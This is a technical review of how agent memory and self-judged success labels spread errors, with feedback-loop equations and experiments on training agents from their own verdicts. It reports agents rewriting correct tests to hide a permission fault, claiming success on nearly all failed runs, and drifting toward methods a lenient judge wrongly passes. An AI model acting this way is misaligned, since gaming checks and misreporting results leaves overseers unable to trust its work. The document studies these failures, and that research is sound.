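Some lessons are too specific, while others apply too widely because they leave out the conditions under which they work. Hippo produced an example on a shopping site. After eight failed attempts to work out how much a customer had spent on food, the model concluded that the agent should add each item's share of the shipping cost. On a later question about home decoration, the agent with this lesson succeeded in all eight attempts, while the agent without memory failed all eight. On another question, the agent with the lesson split the shipping cost equally between the items and failed every time. The lesson did not make clear when an equal split was correct.

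A stored lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies, because many systems rewrite old lessons as new attempts come in. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this rewriting with puzzles based on ARC-AGI, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. GPT-5.4 could solve 19 of the puzzles without memory. The system then gave the model the correct solutions to those puzzles and had it turn them into general strategies, so the model was not learning from mistaken attempts.

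When the model wrote the strategies from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the memory. Its accuracy fell to 53% by the tenth round when it instead updated the memory after each puzzle. The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but in the results this is roughly the accuracy.

A repeat of the experiment with ten runs makes chance an unlikely explanation. On 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles, and 38.5% after ten passes. Zhang and colleagues also report that 11 of the 33 puzzles went unsolved in all ten runs after the first pass. This is weaker evidence of harm, because they had selected puzzles that the agent solved at least once without memory, and new runs without memory would probably have failed to solve some of them too.

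The written strategies show how the damage happens. When the model had to update its memory at every step, it often merged puzzles that followed different rules. Repeated rewriting also removed the conditions that limited a lesson to one kind of task. In ALFWorld, for example, placing an object and cleaning it before placing it are separate types of task. As the model rewrote its lessons about one type, they increasingly interfered with the other. On a series of 15 science tasks, a continually updated memory accumulated overgeneral lessons at about five times the rate of memories built separately for each task. A language model judged which lessons were overgeneral, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

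Even one bad entry in an agent's memory can visibly affect its performance. One workflow stored in memory for the WebShop benchmark encouraged the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying a product. Deleting this workflow raised the agent's success rate.

Zhang and colleagues then changed what the model could do during an update, while keeping the puzzles and their order the same:

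| How the system updates its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| The model only adds lessons and can see the old ones | 50.0% |
| The model adds and deletes lessons but cannot edit them | 64.0% |
| The model only adds lessons and cannot see the old ones | 70.0% |
| The system keeps the original solutions and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

The figures from Zhang and colleagues do not clearly support their claim that rewriting lessons is the most damaging step. Preventing the model from rewriting old lessons raised accuracy by only 7 points when it could still see them. Hiding them added another 20 points. A model that sees its old lessons may repeat their mistakes in new ones, even if it leaves the old text unchanged. None of these methods matched the original solutions, so some information was also lost when the model first wrote a lesson.

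Hippo's results on WebArena also suggest that rewriting lessons is risky. With GPT-5.6 Sol and no memory, the agent completed 64.2% of the tasks. It completed 72.9% when the system could add and delete lessons, 70.1% when it could only add them, and 54.6% when it could repeatedly rewrite them.

More capable models do not avoid the problem entirely. Zhang and colleagues let four models manage their own memory through a coding tool, which they could use to inspect, edit and delete lessons freely. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still above its score without memory. Part of these declines may be due to chance, because the highest of many scores is usually a lucky one.

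Keeping records of past attempts is a simple alternative to writing lessons. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini completed 54% of tasks without memory and 90% with summarized records of all past attempts. With four methods that turned the same attempts into lessons, it completed between 58% and 85%. Records had a less consistent advantage in AppWorld, where lessons written with ACE sometimes worked better.

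A record of an attempt preserves the circumstances in which a step worked, so the agent can compare them with its new task. But records take up more space than the lessons drawn from them, and they do not correct a wrong success label.

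## How a false success spreads through memory

A false success does more damage when the agent reuses the episode. If the new attempt repeats the mistake and the judge passes it again, memory contains two episodes with the same error. This is a confirmation loop, in which a stored error shapes later attempts that then appear to support it.

### From one wrong query to the next

The database agent studied by Asadolahi and colleagues can illustrate each step. It writes SQL database queries to answer the 1,534 questions in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark about real databases. The same model plans each query, writes it and grades the result.

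Suppose a user asks how many customers ordered something in March. The agent's query counts orders instead, so a customer who ordered twice counts twice. The query runs without an error and returns a plausible number. When the model grades the result, it repeats the misreading that produced the query, so it labels the episode a success. The system stores the question, the query and the label together.

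Later, another user asks how many customers ordered in June. The agent retrieves the four most similar past episodes, including the March query with its positive label. Agents tend to copy a retrieved episode when the new task resembles the old one, so this agent changes the month and keeps the mistake. The grader passes the new query too. When a user asks about April, the agent retrieves both queries. They look like two independent confirmations of the method, although the agent copied the June query from the March one.

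A false success does not always spread. The system may retrieve other episodes, the agent may notice that the old query counts orders, or the grader may reject the second attempt.

### More retrieval and more trust

The loop starts when a model endorses its own wrong answer. Asadolahi and colleagues measured how often this happens by having models answer factual questions and grade their answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 mini 54%, and the larger GPT-5.4 41%. The procedure for establishing the correct answers differed between models, so we can't use these figures to rank them. But they show that a fairly capable model can endorse many of its wrong answers, even on short factual questions.

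When most answers are wrong, this leniency fills the memory with errors. In one set of 300 answers, Haiku labelled 144 as correct, and 129 of those were wrong. It must have accepted at least 45% of the wrong answers in that set, so its leniency evidently varies between samples.

Once a wrong episode has a positive label, it can gain influence in two ways. The system may retrieve it more often, and the agent may trust it more after reading it. Asadolahi and colleagues define an episode's influence as the product of the two:

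influence = chance of retrieval × trust in the label

Some systems are more likely to retrieve episodes with high scores. In the version that Asadolahi and colleagues analyze, the chance of retrieving an episode is proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is its stored score from 0 to 1 and T sets how strongly scores affect retrieval. Suppose a memory holds 80 correct and 20 wrong episodes, and T makes an episode with a score of 1 ten times as likely to be retrieved as one with a score of 0. If the scores are accurate, the wrong episodes account for 20/(20 + 800), or 2.4%, of retrievals. If the judge gives every episode a score of 1, the wrong episodes account for 20%, about eight times as much.

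The database agent retrieves episodes only by similarity, so a false label can affect only how much it trusts the episodes it retrieves. If the agent follows 60% of examples marked correct and 15% of those marked wrong, falsely labeling a wrong episode a success makes the agent four times as likely to follow it. In a system that also retrieves by score, the false label also makes the episode more likely to be retrieved. The two effects multiply, so the episode's influence in this example would increase about 33-fold.

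These calculations compare an accurately labelled memory with a mislabelled one at a single moment. Asadolahi and colleagues use a second set of equations to find out whether contamination grows from one round of tasks to the next.

### Where the loop settles

Let p be the contamination of the memory. Let e₀ be the agent's failure rate when its memory contains no such errors. The coupling κ (kappa) is the amount by which the failure rate rises as p goes from 0 to 1. The failure rate is then

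e = e₀ + κp

with a maximum of 1. The judge labels the new attempts, and the contamination formula from the first section gives the share of wrong episodes among the new success labels. The loop reaches a steady state when this share equals the contamination already in memory:

p = eℓ / (eℓ + (1−e)s)

Replacing e with e₀ + κp and multiplying out gives a quadratic equation for p:

κ(ℓ−s)p² + (e₀(ℓ−s) + s − κℓ)p − e₀ℓ = 0

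For the database agent, Asadolahi and colleagues measured κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76, s = 0.90 and e₀ = 0.32. With these values, the equation becomes −0.0532p² + 0.5664p − 0.2432 = 0. Its solutions are 0.45 and about 10, and the second is impossible because p is a share.

The table shows the loop starting from a memory without errors. For simplicity, each round's memory contains only the attempts labelled successful in the previous round.

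| Round | Contamination of memory | Agent's failure rate | Contamination of the new success labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 32% | 28% |
| 2 | 28% | 43% | 39% |
| 3 | 39% | 47% | 43% |
| 4 | 43% | 48% | 44% |
| 5 | 44% | 49% | 45% |

Feedback raises contamination from 28% in a single pass to 45%, close to the observed 42%. Asadolahi and colleagues also report that contamination rose over the series of tasks before levelling off.

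Contamination also settles at 45% if it starts higher. If every supposed success in memory were wrong at the start, contamination would fall to 66% after one round, 53% after two and 48% after three. It would fall because the agent still solves some tasks despite its bad memory, and those successes dilute the errors. The loop therefore partly corrects itself, but contamination never falls below the level set by the agent's failure rate and the judge's errors.

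A stricter judge lowers that level considerably. The second row of the next table replaces the database agent's leniency with 0.31, Haiku's leniency rate on factual questions, and keeps the other values the same.

| Leniency | Contamination without feedback | Contamination with feedback | Agent's failure rate with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 28% | 45% | 49% |
| 0.31 | 14% | 18% | 39% |

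Feedback adds about 16 points of contamination with the lenient judge and 4 with the stricter one. A judge that stops more errors at the start also prevents later copies of them.

In these equations, such a loop can end with a memory of nothing but errors labelled as successes only if an agent with that memory fails every time. The database agent still answered 39% of questions correctly when all four retrieved episodes were false successes, so it was far from failing every time.

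### How well the equations fit the database agent

The close match between the predicted contamination of 45% and the observed 42% is weaker evidence of a feedback loop than it appears. The agent failed 46% of the questions when it used its self-graded memory. With this failure rate and the measured leniency and sensitivity, the one-pass formula also gives a contamination of 42%. The observed contamination therefore follows from the agent's overall failure rate, whatever caused the failures.

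The case for feedback depends on how often the agent would have failed with a clean memory. Asadolahi and colleagues use 32%, its failure rate on questions for which it retrieved no false successes. But without any memory, the same agent failed 47.6% of the questions. If the judge had graded those attempts with the same leniency and sensitivity, 43% of its success labels would have been wrong even without feedback.

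These numbers have two possible explanations, and both are probably true to some extent. A clean memory might itself cut failures from about 48% to 32%, with false successes cancelling most of that benefit. Questions with clean retrieved episodes might also be easier, because they resemble questions that the agent could already answer.

Asadolahi and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained the relation by estimating κ separately for simple, moderate and challenging questions. The values were 0.32, 0.40 and 0.34, so BIRD's difficulty ratings do not explain it. But the three categories are broad, and questions within each can still differ a lot. For example, one database may have confusing column names, which would cause errors in both the old queries and the new one.

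Another of their results suggests that this happened. When they recalculated κ using the eight most similar past episodes instead of the four the agent had retrieved, without rerunning the agent, the estimate rose from 0.38 to 0.44. Episodes the agent never read cannot have misled it, so at least part of the relation probably reflects groups of questions that are hard for the same reason.

A repair method that marks down suspicious episodes improved the same agent's accuracy, which is stronger evidence that the labels matter. Even without the repair, the agent's self-graded memory helped slightly despite containing many false successes. The agent answered 54.0% of questions correctly with this memory and 52.4% without any memory.

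The equations also simplify how memory works. They assume that:

- every task draws on a memory with the same average contamination, although real errors cluster around particular kinds of task;
- each additional false success does the same amount of harm, although the measured failure rate with four out of four was 61%, below the 70% that a straight line gives;
- the judge's leniency and sensitivity never change;
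- only episodes labelled as successes affect the agent, so false warnings play no part.

Asadolahi and colleagues also measured κ with a slightly different definition from the one in the equations. The equations use the share of false successes among episodes labelled as successes, while the measurement uses their share among all retrieved episodes, including those labelled as failures. Using the second definition throughout lowers the predicted contamination from 45% to about 41%, which is still close to the observed value.

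How errors cluster matters most in practice. An average contamination of 45% could mean that nearly all stored queries about one database are wrong while most of those about another are right. The operator would see an agent with acceptable overall accuracy that keeps failing on the same kind of question.

### Errors that return after deletion

An operator can delete a bad lesson from memory, but the agent may already have followed it in many attempts, and the records of those attempts remain. Suppose a household agent has stored the lesson that it should search every drawer before looking on any shelf. It follows this lesson in ten tasks and succeeds in six, slowly. After the operator deletes the lesson, the system reads the records of the six successes, finds that they all began with the drawers, and writes the same lesson again.

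Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They propose Anti-Persistence, a design that stores records of attempts and their outcomes but no lessons. Before each task, the system retrieves up to five similar attempts. It can show them to the agent directly, or have a model write guidance from them, such as a strategy based on the successes or warnings based on the failures. The system chooses among these options based on which ones worked on similar tasks. After the task, it deletes the guidance.

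Wang and colleagues compared this design with three others on household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments, using three openly available models. Each system went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. The researchers then froze its memory and tested it on new tasks. The table gives the average success rate over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the memory keeps | Success rate on new tasks |
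|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Lessons and records of attempts | 49.3% |
| Records of attempts | 53.5% |
| Records of attempts, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |

Adding lessons to the records lowered the average by about 4 points, while writing temporary guidance from the same kind of records raised it by about 6. Anti-Persistence did best in seven of the nine combinations. It averaged 9.3 model calls per task, about the same as the 9.5 for records alone, because it sometimes skipped the guidance and sometimes finished tasks in fewer steps.

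A more direct comparison kept the method for writing guidance the same and changed only whether the system stored or deleted the guidance. Deleting it gave better results for both models on both kinds of task. With Llama 4 Scout, deletion raised the success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% on household tasks and from 34.0% to 46.3% on shopping. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, it raised the rate from 92.7% to 96.0% on household tasks and from 47.3% to 54.0% on shopping.

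These results support keeping records instead of lessons, but stored lessons can do harm even when they don't lead to new ones. They may distract the agent or fail to fit the new task. In another test on the shopping tasks, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen lessons for quality and added the approved ones to Anti-Persistence as a fixed set. The success rate fell from 56% to 44%. Error reproduction cannot explain this drop, because the fixed lessons could not lead to new stored lessons.

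To look for the cycle, Wang and colleagues traced each new lesson back to the stored lessons the agent had read during the attempts that produced it. They flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate on test tasks was at least 5 percentage points lower when it retrieved the lesson than when it did not. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama 4 Scout on household tasks.

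This evidence shows only an association. Lessons retrieved for harder kinds of task will look harmful even if they are sound, and new lessons from those tasks will look harmful too, even if they inherited no mistake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not report how many lessons were in each group. They also did not delete a lesson containing a known error and check whether the error came back.

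Regularly deleting poor lessons did not solve the problem in their tests. They adapted a system called AutoRefine, which removes the lowest-scoring fifth of its well-tested lessons every two rounds. It beat the plain lesson memory in one of six settings, tied in one and did worse in four. AutoRefine also retrieves and writes lessons differently, so these results do not isolate the effect of deletion. An operator could also delete the later lessons and records that a bad lesson had influenced, but the system would need to track which lessons the agent read in each attempt.

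Anti-Persistence does not completely break the cycle either. Temporary guidance can still mislead the agent, and the record of that attempt stays in memory. If the record wrongly marks the attempt as a success, later guidance will be drawn from it as if it showed what works.

### Fewer checks after a success

Real successes can also start a loop, because an agent that has succeeded before is less likely to check its work. Xu and colleagues, whose calendar service silently renamed a field, measured how often agents searched the service's documentation before making a change. Agents without experience searched it in every run when only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs when a number had changed its meaning. Agents with one earlier success searched it in at most 6% of runs, whether or not that experience was still valid.

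The agents often had access to the correct information. In runs where the tool's definition listed the new field, agents with outdated experience still succeeded only 49% of the time. One model noticed that the definition no longer included the field for an event's duration but used the field anyway, reasoning that the tool had accepted it before.

The agent succeeded less often after a change when the conversation contained more earlier tasks. With complete documentation, its success rate was 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. The share of runs in which it searched the documentation fell from 4% to zero.

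An agent that judges its own success would probably store these failures as successes. With complete documentation, the agent reported that the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs with outdated experience. If a system stored those reports as successes, they would appear to confirm the old method again and perhaps give the agent even less reason to check. Xu and colleagues did not test this. All the earlier tasks in their experiment were real successes, and they did not store the failed attempts and then run more tasks.

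The problem appeared in every form of memory tested, but to different degrees. On tasks that required remembering something from an earlier request, outdated experience lowered the success rate by 53 points compared with valid experience when the whole earlier conversation remained in view. The loss was 20 to 30 points when the agent had a memory file, retrieved notes or a stored script. Agents with notes also searched the documentation more often, in 24% to 34% of runs instead of 2%. A conversation contains the exact call that worked, which may make that call especially easy to copy.

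### Notes that change the judge

Memory can also affect the label itself if the model that judges an attempt reads notes from earlier sessions. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models write notes during harmless conversations, then gave them those notes in a new session with a different task. In one set of conversations, a user described a painful event and asked for kindness. In another, a user complained that uncritical feedback had let mistakes through. In a third setting, the agent repaired outdated software tests, where changing the test was the right thing to do.

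The notes changed how the models evaluated later work:

| Source of the notes | Later behaviour | Model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for kindness | Approves a wrong mathematical solution | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 29% |
| Requests for kindness | Approves a wrong mathematical solution | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16% | 22% |
| Complaints about uncritical feedback | Claims that a sound argument is flawed | Claude Opus 4.7 | about 1% | 60% |
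| Repairs of outdated tests | Changes a correct test so that it hides a fault | Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 82% |
| Repairs of outdated tests | Changes a correct test so that it hides a fault | Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 5% |

In the terms used here, the requests for kindness raised the models' leniency, and the complaints lowered their sensitivity. The loop equations treat both as constant. As a rough illustration, with the database agent's other values, raising leniency from 0.22 to 0.29 would increase the steady-state contamination from about 12% to 17%. If these extra false successes led to more notes that encourage approval, leniency could rise again. Liang and colleagues did not test repeated rounds of this kind.

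The altered tests are a more serious problem for a memory system, because they can defeat an external check. In one case, a permission check wrongly gave administrator rights to any unknown role, and a correct test detected the fault. The agent could not edit the faulty code. When it had notes from its earlier repairs, it often rewrote the test to expect the faulty result. Across the five Claude models, 79% of the tests that stopped detecting a fault had changed in this way. Every test then passed, so a system that counts passing tests as success would store the episode as one and might later recommend the same repair.

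All five Claude models hid faults more often when working from their own notes than from the full record of the same repair sessions. Sonnet 5 did so in 82% of runs with its notes, but in less than 1% with the full record. In their notes, the models often turned a procedure that suited one situation into a general rule, such as updating the test whenever it disagrees with the code. The full record preserves the reason for each repair, which helps a careful model see that the new case is different.

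This seems to conflict with the results from Xu and colleagues, where full conversations did more harm than notes. The kind of error may explain the difference. The exact details in a conversation mislead the agent when an interface has changed, but they help when a rule is too broad because they show where it stops applying.

The size of the effect varied widely between models, and Fable 5 was the least affected in several tests. Liang and colleagues also designed the later tasks to make the notes misleading and loaded the notes automatically in every session. A real system might not retrieve a note about a user's exam while grading a database query. A developer can partly avoid this route by running the judge in a separate call without the agent's notes, but the judge might still read the agent's reasoning, which may repeat what the notes recommend.

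### When a loop corrects itself

An agent can correct an error in its memory if it acts on the error and sees that something went wrong. If a recommended function crashes every time, the agent will probably stop using it. The wrong customer count is more persistent because each new query runs normally and returns a believable number.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, agents that used the outdated method and then read back what the service had stored corrected the error in 94 of 97 runs. Few agents read it back without being told to. Telling agents to read back every change raised success from 46% to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% when the documentation did not explain what the numbers meant, but it also more than doubled the number of model calls. Announcing that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%.

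Agents can also copy a checking habit from memory. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier task with a handwritten one that included reading back the result, agents checked in 84% of later runs, up from 30%, and succeeded in 88%. Storing the check along with the procedure may therefore prevent false successes when an agent reuses a procedure that worked before.

Agents sometimes fail to act on an error even when they are shown evidence of it. In another version of the test, the service returned the stored object after every change, so the agent did not have to ask for it. Success rose from 45% to 79%, but in 59 of the 77 remaining failures the agent received an object that showed the error and did nothing about it.

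A correction can also be partial or temporary. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory wrongly recorded that it was in a bathroom and that a metal pot held an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. Its updated memory had the right room but the wrong contents for the pot. Later, the memory listed the wrong room again, although nothing in the environment had changed. The false entry about the pot eventually disappeared, but the agent never recorded that the pot was empty.

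False warnings are the hardest errors to correct through experience because, unlike an agent that follows bad advice, an agent that avoids an option gets no new evidence about it. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of a service that repeatedly times out. The agent stores the conclusion that the service has failed and avoids it in later sessions, even if it was working again an hour later. When the agent completes its tasks by a slower route, those successes may seem to confirm that it was right to avoid the service.

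Du describes a proposed remedy that requires every lesson to cite the episodes that support it. This makes the lesson easier for a person to review, but the cited episodes can be real and still misleading. For example, a tool that fails 15% of the time will fail about three times in 20 uses, which is enough to support a warning against it even though it usually works. *Belief Memory* instead proposes storing several possible conclusions, such as a temporary outage and a permanent fault, each with a probability. This keeps the better explanation available, but the agent still needs new evidence to know which one is right.

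The agent can get that evidence by occasionally retrying an option that memory advises against. Anti-Persistence does something similar when it chooses how to use past attempts. It picks an option at random one time in ten during training and gives extra credit to options it has rarely tried, so an early failure does not permanently rule out an option. The same approach could apply to tools and services, but each retry risks a worse result for the user whose task is the test.

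## Training a model on attempts it judged successful

In the systems described so far, the model's weights stay fixed, so a false success can mislead the agent only when the system retrieves it or something derived from it. Developers can also train the model on its labelled episodes, which changes the weights. The effect of a false success then carries into every later task, and an operator cannot remove it by emptying the memory.

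### Two ways to learn from success labels

The simpler method is filtered imitation. The agent attempts many tasks, a judge labels the attempts, and the developer discards those labelled as failures. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the actions in the remaining attempts. The model therefore learns to copy false successes, while false failures only reduce the number of good examples. If half of all attempts fail, 31% of those kept by the example judge from the first section are failures. The model may still improve, because this is lower than the 50% failure rate across all its attempts.

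Reinforcement learning also uses the attempts labelled as failures. In one common version, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each label (1 for success, 0 for failure) with the group's average. If the judge passes six of eight attempts, the average is 0.75, so each passed attempt scores +0.25 and each rejected one −0.75. Training makes the actions in passed attempts more likely and those in rejected attempts less likely. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle can repeat hundreds of times. A false failure now does some harm, because the model learns to avoid a method that worked. The repetition also gives the model many chances to learn behaviour that the judge wrongly accepts.

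The judge is often a different model from the agent, but an agent can also judge itself. *CUARewardBench* (2025) notes that UI-TARS-2, an agent that operates computers, judged its own attempts at general web tasks during reinforcement learning.

### What wrong labels do to the training signal

Suppose an agent that uses a certain method succeeds with probability P. With sensitivity s and leniency ℓ, the judge's average label for this method is

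expected label = sP + ℓ(1−P) = ℓ + (s−ℓ)P

If the model labels a share s of its successful attempts and a share ℓ of its failed attempts as successes, a method's average label is ℓ plus its true success rate multiplied by s−ℓ. The ℓ term is the same for every method, so it cancels when training compares attempts with one another. With s = 0.9 and ℓ = 0.4, a method that works 70% of the time gets an average label of 0.75, and one that works 30% of the time gets 0.55. The better method still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20, so training needs more attempts to favour it reliably. If s equals ℓ, all methods get the same average label, and if s is below ℓ, training favours the worse method.

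By this measure, an agent would learn very little from some of the judges described earlier. The value of s−ℓ was 0.14 for the database agent that graded its own queries and about 0.07 for Gemini 3 Flash on WebArena's shopping tasks.

This calculation assumes that the judge is equally lenient towards every failure. Suppose instead that an agent has two ways of handling orders. With the careful method, it succeeds 60% of the time and reports its failures openly, so the judge passes only 10% of them. With the quick method, it succeeds 30% of the time and always claims success, and the judge passes 80% of the failures. The judge passes 90% of real successes in both cases. The expected labels are:

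- careful method: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58
- quick method: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.83

Training therefore favours the quick method, although that method works half as often. The next table starts with an agent that uses the quick method in 5% of its attempts. After each round of filtered imitation, the agent adopts the mix of methods in the attempts the judge passed.

| Rounds of training | Attempts using the quick method | Labelled successes | True successes | Judge's leniency |
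|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 59% | 59% | 16% |
| 5 | 24% | 64% | 53% | 35% |
| 10 | 65% | 74% | 40% | 64% |
| 20 | 99% | 83% | 30% | 79% |

An audit before training would find that the judge is fairly good, with a sensitivity of 90% and a leniency of 16%. The judge doesn't change during training, but its leniency rises because the agent produces more of the failures that the judge mislabels as successes, so a developer who looks only at the labels sees steady improvement.

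### An early success with filtered imitation

In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used model judges to train agents that operate phones. The judges read screenshots directly or worked from written descriptions of them. On WebArena, the three main versions of the judge agreed with the benchmark's checks on 74% to 82% of attempts. The agent failed about 85% of the tasks, so a judge that rejected every attempt would have agreed slightly more often. On Android tasks, agreement with human labels was 90% to 93%.

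For training, the judge labelled individual steps, and the model imitated only those judged to bring the task closer to completion. People agreed with the judge on 43 of 50 sampled steps from the iPhone experiment.

| Test tasks completed | Before training | After imitating all attempts | After imitating the steps the judge approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone (52 tasks) | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Android (96 tasks) | 15 | 18.9 | 26 |

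The Android results after training are averages of three runs. Imitating every attempt helped even without the judge's filtering, which accounts for about half the gain on iPhone and two thirds on Android. Training on a fixed set of attempts also limits the damage from a biased judge, because the model does not keep adapting to the judge.

Model-labelled data is not necessarily worse than human demonstrations. Pan and colleagues checked demonstrations from a widely used Android dataset and found that about 36% had failed, mostly because people stopped early, did the wrong task or got a detail wrong.

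### Web and computer-use agents since 2025

Developers now use judges for both imitation learning and reinforcement learning, sometimes on the same agent. In *Weblica* (2026), a GPT-4o judge selected 51,700 web episodes for imitation and then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The judge agreed with people on 88% of episodes.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained a desktop agent on the verdicts of a small judge that saw only the request and the final screenshot. They also tried to undo the judge's errors by reversing the formula above:

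corrected label = (label − ℓ) / (s−ℓ)

With s = 0.9 and ℓ = 0.4, a success label is corrected to 1.2 and a failure label to −0.8. The average corrected label then equals the true success rate. The table gives success rates for agents trained separately on each operating system.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on raw labels | Trained on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
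| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

Even the raw labels helped on all three systems. The extra gain from the correction is harder to explain. For any one operating system, the correction shifts and stretches all labels in the same way, so in theory it should not change which attempts training reinforces. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge this but note that the size of the rewards can affect training in practice. The correction also cannot help with a judge that is more lenient towards certain failures, because it assumes the same leniency for all of them. To estimate the two error rates, the researchers needed ground-truth labels for a third of their tasks.

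*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared learned judges with OSWorld's rule-based checks as sources of reward. Its own judge, also called SeekJudge, searches an episode for the relevant screenshots and examines them one at a time. Averaged over two models and three groups of tasks, agents trained with SeekJudge had a test success rate 3.3 percentage points higher than agents trained with the rule-based checks, even though the final scoring also used those checks.

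During training, both the judge and the rules labelled every attempt, so the researchers could see whether the agent was learning the task or learning to satisfy the judge. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B over 75 training steps, in percentage points except for the last column:

| Source of reward | Rise in attempts the judge passed | Rise in attempts the rules passed | Judge's pass rate minus the rules', start → end | Success on test tasks |
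|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 → 0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 8.2 → 12.4 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 → 17.7 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 → −13.9 | 25.6% |

CUAJudge's labels changed much as in the invented example. At first, it passed fewer attempts than the rules did, but by the end it passed far more, and only about a sixth of the apparent improvement remained when measured by the rules. OS-Themis passed few attempts throughout, and the agent trained with it also learned little, so a low pass rate is not enough to make a judge useful.

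The rules are sometimes wrong. On another benchmark, a person reviewed 71 episodes where the rules and a different judge disagreed, and agreed with the judge on 48. Some of the unconfirmed improvement may therefore have been real. SeekJudge's success also depended partly on the rules, because Wan and colleagues used about 1,000 rule-labelled attempts to convert its ratings into rewards. They tried a version fitted without those attempts in only one setting, where it still beat the rules by 6 points.

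Other developers have tried to make judges harder for agents to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes ZeroGUI, which accepts an attempt only if the judge's answers to several queries all agree, and WebRL, which trains its judge on the agent's own attempts. The survey still lists robustness under continued training as an open problem.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

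A model can also create its own labels without judging any single answer. It answers the same question many times and treats the most common answer as correct. Training then rewards the answers that match. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested this on mathematics in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 32 answers per problem.

At first, the model improved about as fast as one trained with the correct answers. On all three training sets, its accuracy on held-out problems peaked at roughly twice the original level. But on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 hard problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model's reward for agreement jumped. The model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree.

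The early success is possible even though the majority answer is often wrong, because most of the individual rewards can still be correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of training with imperfect labels, describes a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers still differ from it and correctly receive no reward.

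In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found a second reason. Each training update combines many problems, and unrelated errors largely cancel out. In their main model's first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. The combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these, because the other problems outweighed the wrong label. In another test, randomly reversing 30% of the correct labels left the direction of the update unchanged, but that direction was destroyed when the same share was reversed by a common rule that penalized the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones.

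Errors stop cancelling once a model gives the same wrong answer to many problems. *Co-rewarding* (2025) shows a model reasoning correctly through a problem and then writing "0" as its final answer to match the consensus. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the accuracy of the majority answers fell steadily before the model's performance dropped, and removing the wrong labels from training kept performance stable. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse in performance to training on one problem changing the answers to others, and reports a worse collapse with larger training sets. Consistent with this, Shafayat and colleagues found that their model did not lose accuracy when it trained on just 30 problems.

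Collapse seems to be the usual result of long training on self-agreement. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that nearly all settings eventually got worse, and even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), the only model that stayed stable during long training on majority answers was one specialized in mathematics. Shafayat and colleagues avoided or delayed it in three ways:

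- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers (1% of the data was enough).
- They took the majority answers from the original model, so the labels could not drift as the model changed.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems.

Self-agreement also cannot reveal a mistake that a model makes consistently, such as the misreading of "last month" described earlier, so training will reinforce it.

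### How much label error reinforcement learning tolerates

Experiments that reverse labels at random mostly support the formula. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reports that training improves a model when s exceeds ℓ, stalls when they are equal and makes the model worse when ℓ is higher. But at the same value of s−ℓ, false successes often did more damage than false failures.

Models can learn even when many of the rewards are wrong. In one experiment reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, and to 76% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts slow learning at worst.

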